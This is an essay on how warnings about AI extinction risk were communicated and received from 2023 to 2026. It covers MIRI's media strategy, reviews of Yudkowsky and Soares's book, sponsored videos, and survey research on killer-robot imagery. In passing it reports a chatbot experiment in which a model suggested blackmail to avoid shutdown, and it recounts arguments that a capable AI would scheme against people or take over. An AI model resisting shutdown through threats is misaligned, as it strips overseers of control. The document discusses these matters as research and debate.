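In June 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that the publicity had succeeded too soon. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty. If so, people would spend the next few years enjoying the benefits of AI and suffering some of its ordinary harms, but nothing close to a catastrophe. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 might look silly, which is how many people remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that warned of economic and ecological collapse. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed, and leaders would be harder to persuade a second time, when the real danger might be approaching.

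Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear differed from the one that Terminator pictures inspired, because he expected the ridicule to come from a prediction that people had taken seriously and that appeared to have failed. He wanted advocates to communicate more carefully, explain that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, avoid gloating, and cooperate with researchers working on present harms, partly because those researchers might look right in five years' time. He also warned that most AI researchers probably still did not regard extinction as a serious and imminent concern, whatever the list of signatories suggested.

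One reader replied that even if the most powerful systems were decades away, AI would be doing impressive things by 2033 and people would expect more to follow, so few would think that the advocates of 2023 had cried wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted this as a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another reader disagreed, arguing that if AI became more impressive without doing large-scale harm, the public would conclude that it was safe, and critics would accuse the "doomers" of having delayed something wonderful. Others doubted that AI would ever seem so harmless, since one chatbot had already been linked to a suicide.

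Some of the expected backlash came. Weiss-Blatt later described a year in which the mood shifted from AI as a threat to AI as an opportunity, and advocates started to talk about national security instead of extinction. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz regretted the March 2023 letter because critics had used it for years to "browbeat or mock" anyone who suggested that advanced AI might be dangerous, treating them all as supporters of a six-month pause. He thought the extinction statement was better because it did not propose a policy that its signatories would have to defend.

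Prominent people still signed statements about AI risk after the setback. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement against building superintelligence for the time being, which asked for much more than the 2023 statement had. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from both left and right, and no open letter about AI safety had attracted a broader group.

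By late 2026 some of the strongest language was coming from governments. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech, published as "We need to draw a line in the sand" (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, an idea close to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks, which Britain would pursue while it chaired the G20 in 2027.

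The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026).

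Ó hÉigeartaigh chose 2028 as his example, so events could still prove him partly right. But three and a half years after he wrote, senior politicians were repeating the warnings he had expected to embarrass them, and the readers who thought visible progress would keep the subject alive had made the better forecast. Action has been slower to follow. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September 2026, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come first. Krueger told the Canadian committee that the world was still not taking the steps needed to reduce the risk. He blamed the growing power of AI companies and the belief that a race with China was inevitable, and did not mention ridicule as a remaining obstacle.

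## MIRI's return to the press, 2023 to 2026

Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was part of MIRI's return to the press, ten years after it cut back its public outreach. MIRI's list of its media appearances starts in February 2023, with Yudkowsky's episode of the podcast *Bankless*, "We're All Gonna Die". By the end of July he had given a TED talk, spoken to Fox News and Bloomberg, and discussed the danger with Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman, on Crenshaw's podcast.

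Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive that autumn, explained the change in a strategy update. MIRI had lost hope in research and become slightly more hopeful about persuasion. Nate Soares had written in 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then made some staff think there was even less time to find a better approach. The public and policymakers were also more receptive than MIRI had expected, and the *TIME* article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and expected to put policy and communications ahead of research.

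Bourgon also attended a Senate forum that year on "doomsday scenarios". Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by giving each of the seventeen participants up to thirty seconds to state their probability of doom. Some attendees found it surreal that the question came up in the Senate. In March, people at the White House had laughed at Yudkowsky's prediction.

Bourgon did not mention ridicule, either as a reason for MIRI's quieter years or as a danger that had passed. His surprise suggests that MIRI's opinion of the public had been too low. But MIRI formed that opinion before ChatGPT, when people had less reason to take the argument seriously, so it may have been accurate at the time.

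One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She thought MIRI was better at research than at publicity, and that scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies needed stronger technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. Her objection was about where a small staff could do the most good, much like MIRI's own reasoning in 2013.

### Blunt on purpose

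In 2024 MIRI's communications manager published a plan for reaching the public. MIRI wanted the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems, and believed that politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that everyone would otherwise die. It also hoped to reach politicians' advisers, particularly those with national security experience, and the voters whom elected politicians want to please. It did not expect to convince most AI experts.

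Several people had advised the manager to be more diplomatic, and to build credibility and not risk it by being weird. Sandberg had leaned towards similar advice in 2012. MIRI decided against this approach. Other organisations were already being diplomatic, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave a weaker message in public. The manager also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that a moderate message would never produce measures as drastic as the ones MIRI wanted.

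The manager accepted that MIRI "may be discounted or uninvited in the short term" for speaking plainly, but expected its reputation for straight talking to survive.

MIRI had already tried op-eds, podcasts and interviews with newspapers, magazines and radio. It planned to continue with all of them because it couldn't easily measure which worked. The manager imagined a stranger who hears about MIRI on a talk show, looks it up, and finds a website or book that explains the argument properly. The plan therefore included a short book for general readers. MIRI also wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were limited.

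Readers who criticised the plan mostly attacked MIRI's beliefs. One put the chance of extinction below 20 per cent and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80. This reader complained that MIRI's arguments relied on analogies and produced no predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. Another recalled that Yudkowsky had mocked the neural-network approach that later succeeded.

### Whether to chase coverage

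Others who worked on AI safety had argued about publicity as soon as the Future of Life Institute released its pause letter in March 2023. One advocate wanted them to accept almost any interview, arguing that news stories fade within days and that most people knew nothing about the subject. The advocate thought fear of getting a technical detail wrong or meeting a hostile reporter might hold them back, and advised them not to approach reporters who had already treated AI safety as a big joke or called it a corrupt scheme, but to give all the others the benefit of the doubt.

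The advocate guessed that fewer than a quarter of articles would be hostile, and that fewer than a quarter of readers would react badly to the rest. If both guesses were right and the articles had similar readerships, more than half of all readings would go well (0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.56). A person whose first encounter with AI risk was a mocking interview would probably see several serious ones afterwards. This addresses the worry about first impressions, but the advocate had no data on hostile articles or readers' memories.

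The most persistent opponent in that debate feared that people would hear that AI was powerful and miss that it was dangerous, and wasn't worried about mockery. People worried about AI had started DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the critic thought earlier publicity, including Yudkowsky's early writing and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, had done a lot of harm. The advocate replied that the audience was now different, and cited the journalist who had asked about AI risk at the White House. The advocate considered that question a breakthrough, even though the room had laughed at it.

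A journalist who covers AI later urged people in the field to talk to reporters. If they refuse, the journalist argued, company press officers and opponents of AI safety will supply the quotations instead. A single remark can connect a story to the larger danger. For example, an anonymous former OpenAI employee told CNN, for a report on a death linked to ChatGPT, that the leading companies were all rushing to release products. The journalist advised choosing experienced specialists, and suggested that employees who might become whistleblowers should practise first on lower-stakes stories.

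This journalist expected researchers to object that they would be misquoted. The journalist's answer was that this happened less often than they supposed, and that an article with one bad quotation could still do more good than an article that left researchers out. Ó hÉigeartaigh had complained in 2014 about lost qualifiers as well as silliness, and by this time lost qualifiers seem to have been the more common worry.

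### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published MIRI's book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title they meant literally. They argued that developers grow modern AI systems through training and don't understand what results, so nobody can reliably choose a system's goals. From there they repeated MIRI's long-standing argument that a superintelligence would take resources people need. They asked for a worldwide halt to the research and international monitoring of anyone who owned more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024.

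The book reached *The New York Times* bestseller list in early October. Mowshowitz had earlier reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it was number eight in nonfiction on Apple Books and number two in Britain. At the end of the year, MIRI told donors that millions of people had viewed interviews and appearances by the authors. These figures show that the book found an audience, but they don't measure how many readers it persuaded.

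Several reviewers accepted the warning or told readers to take it seriously. Tom Whipple, the science editor of *The Times*, wrote that the authors "make a credible case for not being mad", according to the extracts in Book Marks' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He added that he hoped they were mad, because he could see no way out. David Shariatmadari wrote in *The Guardian* that everyone with an interest in the future had a duty to read them. Paul Wood's article for the American edition of *The Spectator* was headlined *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*. The editor of a British medical journal, Lawson (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, admitted that the message seemed so melodramatic that it "almost brings a blush to write it". Whipple and Lawson both noticed how silly the claim sounded but still took it seriously.

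Others disagreed and gave reasons. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* found the argument compelling but fatally flawed, and wanted people to work on problems such as climate change instead. *Reason*'s review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objected that the book offered thought experiments where an extraordinary claim required extraordinary evidence. Steven Levy of *Wired* thought the book's scenarios too bizarre to be true but couldn't be sure they were wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who reviewed the book for *The Times Literary Supplement*, summed up his advice in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

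Adam Becker's review in *The Atlantic* is harder to classify. Its headline called the authors useful idiots, and he found them condescending and shallow. But his main complaint was that they had no scientific evidence, and he granted that they were sincere.

Prominent publications also mocked the book. In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche likened it to a Scientology manual and said its digressions reminded him of being shut in with annoying students who were trying mushrooms. Grace Byron was milder in *The Washington Post*, though she found some of the parables close to gibberish. In the excerpt published as Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, she wrote that the book sounded like "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". Ball (2025) wrote in *The end is nigh*, a review in the British edition of *The Spectator*, that the parables had the depth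 of "a school play about road safety". Ball also raised serious objections. He thought the book skipped the step from current AI to a superintelligence that no safeguard could stop, and that its proposal to attack countries that broke the ban might start a nuclear war.

The purest ridicule appeared in the *New Statesman*, where Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, wrote that Yudkowsky was "not a serious person" and that treating him as one harmed everybody. He made fun of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, his schooldays and his admirers, and concluded that Yudkowsky had only ever been writing about his own fear of death. Watkins admitted that he couldn't tell readers whether AI would one day kill them. He dismissed the author without answering the question in the book, as people who feared ridicule had predicted.

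But neither Watkins nor Ball mentioned the Terminator. Watkins discussed the film *Her*, in which AI assistants peacefully leave humanity behind, and the picture above Ball's review showed protesters outside Google DeepMind's London office. The book already contained science fiction, with three chapters about Sable, an invented AI that spreads engineered disease. Ball called this sort of thing "third-rate sci-fi", while Watkins thought the Sable chapters were the best in the book. MIRI could have avoided some of these jokes by writing a plainer book, but not the ones about Yudkowsky's life and friends.

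*The New York Times* also treated Yudkowsky very differently from one article to another. Three weeks after Marche's review, Mowshowitz wrote in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* that the newspaper's profile of Yudkowsky was "fair, mostly accurate and in good faith".

### A critic who shares the worry

Some of the most detailed criticism of the book came from Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligent AI. Her review, *More Was Possible*, appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. Some sympathetic bloggers had recommended the book despite their doubts, because it would make more people aware of the danger. Collier refused to do so, arguing that details matter because different accounts of how AI might take over call for different research and different laws.

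Her main objection was to the claim that humanity gets only one chance to build a superintelligence safely. She thought this claim depended on a sudden leap in ability, after which nothing learned from weaker systems would apply. If AI improves continuously, researchers can learn from their mistakes on weaker systems. Yet the authors gave the sudden leap two sentences in the introduction and never defended it. Collier also pointed out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusions in the 2000s, when he expected programmers to write an AI by hand. Neural networks trained on human writing are a very different technology, and she complained that the authors used facts about them only where those facts helped their case.

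Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap. The AIs in the book's own scenario can't improve themselves much until people have already lost control. He compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid. Engineers might have years of experience with spacecraft, but they would get only one attempt because a failure would kill everyone. He agreed that practice on weaker AI might help, but said a weak system may never scheme against people, since it has nothing to gain. The first system to try could therefore be the first one strong enough to succeed.

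Harms is right that steady progress doesn't give anyone a second attempt at the decisive moment. But a weaker version of Collier's point still holds. The chance that the attempt fails depends on how much of the earlier practice carries over, and if a lot of it does, the near-certainty in the book's title is hard to justify. Harms himself said it was hard to tell how closely the first dangerous system would resemble current ones.

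They also disagreed about the limit of eight chips, which Collier said other AI safety organisations thought would wreck the world economy. Harms replied that eight such chips cost more than $200,000 and that few people have them at home. He conceded that MIRI could be abrasive about other people's hopes. Researchers in 2012 had despaired of having this kind of argument in the newspapers, though this one took place in a small magazine and on a forum whose readers already knew the subject.

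### Paid videos

While MIRI was promoting its book, other groups paid video makers to reach people who would never read it. ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel across 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. But a video it paid an established YouTube presenter to make drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

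The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through a scheme with a planned budget of $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, about a dozen experienced video makers finished an eight-week fellowship that required 60 per cent of their output in that time to deal with AI's effects on society. They included former climate campaigners and someone who had made videos about novels.

The examples in the *Inquirer*'s article appeal freely to fear but don't mention the Terminator. One ControlAI collaboration was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper, after which it reached 10 million views. He has since turned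 to invented stories about how AI might take over the world. These examples are too few to establish how often such videos borrow images from films, but in them campaigners chose the kind of headline that researchers used to blame on journalists.

Other sponsored videos avoid the subject of catastrophe and explain, for instance, how quickly AI is improving. Presenters who are paid to share the warning don't necessarily agree with it. Hank Green, the presenter behind *SciShow*, had brought it to his audience, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that while he took all points of view seriously, he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us".

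### What publicity gained and cost

MIRI reported at the end of 2025 that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive over the year, and that various members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. Bourgon had also testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee. These claims come from an appeal for donations, and MIRI itself thought it was too early to judge the book's effect. But some politicians did argue publicly for a ban or a pause. A former British defence secretary wrote *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* for RUSI, a defence think tank. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, called on Britain to lead a pause and mentioned ControlAI.

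There is little sign that mockery cost MIRI money. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million of new donations. Other harm is easier to find. Collier described MIRI as increasingly isolated among AI safety organisations, some of which thought its demands were impossible to carry out. Even a sympathetic reviewer, in Transformer's *Book Review*, called the book a chore to read.

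Opponents also began to treat the movement as a threat. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", and the *Inquirer* reported that an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for fairness in AI, complained that money on both sides had polarised policymakers and drawn attention away from civil rights.

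People disagree about whether the quieter years did any harm. MIRI evidently thought they had in 2024, when it asked people who had "largely kept silent" about the danger to start talking to their friends and families. Wealthy donors had spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions, yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers concerned about AI, found that the public still ranked extinction lowest among its worries about the technology. MIRI's research push in those years had failed, though one employee still thinks it was the right bet.

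People on the other side think the field had already said too much. MIRI kept much of its research private for years because it feared speeding up superintelligence, and the critic in the 2023 debate blamed early warnings for inspiring the companies now racing to build it. Altman gives this view some support, having said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, and Ball notes that Yudkowsky also helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. But that introduction was private, and Yudkowsky had spread his ideas mainly through his own writing, so refusing interviews would have done little to prevent either event.

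## What experiments and surveys show about killer-robot imagery

People who argued about the Terminator mostly relied on their own experience. Social scientists have tested parts of the argument more carefully by counting how often robots appear in newspapers, showing people a Terminator before asking about AI, and polling the public. They seldom measured dismissal directly, so most of their results are only indirect evidence about whether the fear of ridicule is justified.

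### How often the robots appear

A group of digital health researchers gave the name "Terminator syndrome" to the belief that negative news coverage, particularly pictures from the film, had made the public afraid of AI. They worried that this belief might itself discourage AI scientists from dealing with journalists. They ran Google's sentiment-analysis software, which scores how positive or negative a text is, on news about AI from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that the coverage was negative.

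This result counts against the view of roboticists who thought newspapers were turning people against their work. It is weaker evidence about ridicule. The software scores only the words, so a cheerful article about a hospital computer would count as positive even with a picture of a metal skull above it. A joke might count as positive too. Most news about AI has nothing to do with extinction, so the average could stay positive even if journalists mocked AI risk whenever they wrote about it.

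Health reporting shows how the choice of subject affects such averages. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* sampled 90 newspaper articles, most of them British, and found that 78 presented AI as a hopeful development and only four were negative. The most common topic was diagnosis and treatment, which gives reporters little reason to mention killer robots.

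*The guarded engagement loop* describes a large study of headlines from around the world, in which most were neutral and more of the rest were negative than positive. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 70,000 headlines about AI for alarmist language because they thought public fear was out of proportion to what AI could do. However, a headline can be frightening without mocking anyone.

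In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues compared 818 images from articles about AI in six German quality newspapers and magazines, published either in 2019 or in the year beginning in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. People were the most common subject in both periods, usually because the article was about them. Robots fell from 16 per cent of the objects in the pictures to 7 per cent, while computers rose from 9 to 13 per cent.

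Those percentages slightly understate how often a reader would have seen a robot, because many pictures contained several objects. The 67 robots in the later period appeared in at most 10 per cent of the images, and the roughly 35 robots in 2019 appeared in at most 23 per cent. Nearly all the later robots were humanoid. But only 8 per cent of the later articles about generative AI had a picture of a robot. The researchers suggest that journalists who had used ChatGPT began to think of AI as an ordinary computer program.

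Other researchers have found more robots. According to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues used software to sort news images from the website AI Topics, and found that robots were the most common type and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Both results could be right if robot pictures peaked around 2019. The two studies also used different sources, and the German team left out tabloids after finding few illustrated articles about AI in them. The most lurid pictures of the Cambridge centre had appeared in British and American popular media.

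The German study also covers AI in general, so robots could still appear above most articles about extinction even though they appear in 10 per cent of all pictures. Its coders recorded humanoid robots, friendly or not, so their figures don't show how many were Terminators. At least twelve of the sixteen Cambridge stories used the films in some way.

*See Spot save lives* counts film and television references in tweets about the four-legged robots made by Boston Dynamics. Twitter users mentioned *Terminator* 400 times and *Black Mirror* 1,041 times. *Black Mirror* is a television series with an episode about a killer robot dog. Some users mentioned Skynet, the AI in *Terminator*, to express serious suspicion of the links between Boston Dynamics, the military and Google, which then owned the company.

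### What a Terminator picture does to readers

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the effect of pictures. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. Some people also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Some read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Others read both statements or neither. The researchers also assigned each person at random to see no picture, two virtual assistants (Amazon's Echo Dot and Apple's Siri), two harmless real robots, or a set of film villains (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the evil AI in a Marvel superhero film).

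Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI. The researchers reversed the answers on banning and averaged the three into a score from 0 to 4, with higher numbers meaning more support for AI.

The pictures alone made no statistically significant difference, but the text had a small effect. Average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the warning, though neither group differed significantly from people who read no sentence. The pictures mattered a little in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the warning.

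People who saw both the warning and the Terminator picture supported AI less than any of the other fifteen groups. If the picture had made the warning look ridiculous, they should have supported AI about as much as anyone else. This suggests the picture made the warning more alarming, as roboticists feared, rather than easier to dismiss, as AI risk researchers feared. The evidence is thin, because the combined effect was small and each of the sixteen groups had only about 120 people. The researchers also asked about support for AI, not belief in the warning, and a person could think extinction a silly idea but still oppose AI because of jobs.

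Participants also saw the pictures only once, next to a sentence or two, whereas newspaper readers might see the same metal skeleton repeatedly for years. Bingaman and colleagues suggest repeated exposure as a topic for future research.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, had earlier tested the phrase "killer robots" in a survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. They published the experiment in 2018 and describe it in an article for Good Authority. They used the phrase with some people and not with others. They also asked everyone which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered that question before giving their opinion of the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards.

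Neither the name nor the reminder made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just answered questions about the films. Fans may differ from other people in many ways, so the films may not have caused their greater opposition. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, since Young and Carpenter chose at random who got the film questions first, but it comes from a small part of the sample. This effect suggests that thinking about film robots made fans take the weapons more seriously.

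Autonomous weapons are an easier case than AI risk, because the film robot resembles the real subject. When the researchers asked people to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. Carpenter has also written that support for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did not depend on whether the question used that name. She thought the name affected how the media covered the campaign. Campaigners may therefore have gained some attention from a name that put few people off.

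In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues used a national panel survey to look for changes in support for AI. Watching science fiction was related to such changes only under certain conditions.

### What people do with the film

These surveys measure how average answers change, but not what people are thinking when a Terminator comes to mind. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 university students in Budapest about this at length, half in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025, after chatbots had become common. The students were 19 to 23 years old, and none studied science or engineering. Only 15 said they liked science fiction.

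When the interviewers asked for a very negative future involving AI and robots, many of the students thought first of *Terminator*. About a third described that future by naming a film, expecting the interviewer to know what they meant. One simply answered, "Like the Matrix!" The interviewers asked separately what the students expected to happen. Most students did not treat the films as predictions, but they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real.

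Sandberg expected silliness to spread from the film to any theory that resembled it. These students, however, could set aside the far-fetched parts of a film and keep the worry, which is roughly what skluug hoped listeners would do. Their answers also give some support to Muehlhauser's point that people reason from the examples they can remember. When asked to describe a positive future, they gave short, vague answers, such as better healthcare and education, and few could name a film that showed one. But they were talking to a patient interviewer who wanted to hear about the future, and a reader glancing at a headline has less reason to separate the plausible part of a film from the rest.

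### What happens when people read the warning

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public more aware of extinction risks, asked Americans and Dutch people about AI, showed them a news article or video about AI risk, and asked again. Afterward, more of them named AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Women and people with a bachelor's degree were more receptive. Support for military involvement in AI development did not rise.

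In a follow-up with more articles and videos, participants also rated their concern from 0 to 10. An item from *The Economist* raised the median rating by more than 2.5 points. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets might be especially persuasive, which fits the Cambridge founders' belief that a respectable name is valuable.

This design probably exaggerates the effect. Everyone saw an article or video, so there was no comparison group, and people who answer the same question immediately before and after reading about extinction can guess what the researchers hope to find. The surveys also measured concern within minutes, so they don't show whether it lasted. They do show that ordinary coverage of AI risk didn't generally make people laugh it off.

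*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, mostly American and some British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in writing style.

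Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. They also acknowledged that their question about capability partly measured how likely or serious people thought the outcome was.

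The researchers mainly wanted to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was borderline significant after correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

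These results also matter to the argument for silence. If the idea of extinction by AI were enough to trigger Sandberg's silliness heuristic, Hoes and Gilardi's five headlines about it should have left people unmoved or made them more sceptical, but they moved people slightly towards belief. However, the headlines were sober and had no pictures or jokes, so they resembled coverage of the 2023 extinction statement much more than coverage of the Cambridge centre. Bingaman and colleagues tested a Terminator image without an article, so neither study tested the two together. A direct test of the fear would show some readers an article under a picture of a Terminator and others the same article under a portrait of the researcher, then ask both groups whether the argument deserved attention.

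### What the public thinks in 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned). Another 25 per cent had little concern or none. The poll also found that 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

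The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 adults in the last week of September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and Democrats and Republicans largely agreed. The Associated Press story about the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), mentions fiction only to say that the danger of AI escaping human control was "once the stuff of science fiction" and is now an increasingly pressing concern.

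Few of these people can be treating AI risk purely as a joke. Some of the 25 per cent might be, but the pollsters didn't ask why they were unconcerned, and some may have considered the argument and found it weak. Answering "somewhat concerned" doesn't commit anyone to much either. The Existential Risk Observatory uses a harder test. It asks people, without mentioning AI, to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within a century. About 7 per cent of Americans included AI in its early results, and 24 per cent did in a later survey. The later survey had only 300 respondents, so its figure could easily be off by five points. The Observatory also counts "robots" as a mention of AI, so someone who was thinking of the Terminator would be included.

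The polls can't show how killer-robot pictures affected these opinions. Nearly everyone has grown up with the films, so pollsters have no similar population without them to compare. A person who fears Skynet and a person who has read Bostrom would both say they were very concerned. The imagery might have caused people's worry, or it might have delayed it. Respondents had also seen chatbots at work, heard Hinton's warnings and, by September 2026, read about rogue AI agents, which Quinnipiac mentioned when presenting its results.

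According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61 per cent for liberals but was 44 per cent for conservatives. Both groups know the same films, so films are unlikely to explain why concern rose only among liberals, and politics is a more plausible explanation.

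Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans worried 52 per cent more, and autonomous agents 33 per cent. If the films controlled how the public thinks about AI, one would expect the opposite result.

### Scientists, funders and officials

A national poll includes too few scientists, funders or officials to measure their views, but scientists have answered some surveys. Hoes and Gilardi cite one in which the median machine-learning researcher put the probability of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 per cent. If most of the researchers had thought the idea merely silly, the median would presumably have been zero.

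*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, is more relevant to the dismissal of AI risk. Many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least were also the least concerned. This fits Sandberg's view that people rejected the subject before examining it. But experts who have technical reasons to doubt the danger may also see no point in reading about it, and those who are already worried are likely to read more. The survey doesn't show whether the lack of knowledge or the lack of concern came first, or that films influenced either.

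The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* disliked the usual stories about AI, which most of them traced to science-fiction writers rather than to the actual state of the technology. They thought such stories kept the public from understanding what current systems could do. One participant, who worked in the arts and humanities, said that Bostrom's and Tegmark's books contained wonderful stories that made AI risk easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk might lie elsewhere. These experts held the fiction against the subject to some degree, but they complained that it was a distraction and did not call the subject a joke.

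Officials and funders are harder to study, and most of the evidence about them comes from what they did. *Big bang, low bar* points out that in 2023 people were discussing existential risk from AI in the White House and 10 Downing Street while *Nature*'s editors were telling everyone to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editors called such talk fearmongering and wanted attention to go to present risks, so a leading scientific journal was more dismissive than two governments. Hoes and Gilardi later tested on the public whether talk of existential risk distracts from present risks. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accepts that their result counts against a simple form of the distraction argument, but adds that their experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

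Experiments on the public are poor evidence about officials and foundation officers. Someone filling in an online survey can say anonymously that AI might end humanity, but an official who raises it in a meeting, or a foundation officer who recommends a grant, has to say so in front of colleagues. Sandberg's social silliness, the fear of looking foolish by association, would affect them much more than it affects a survey respondent.
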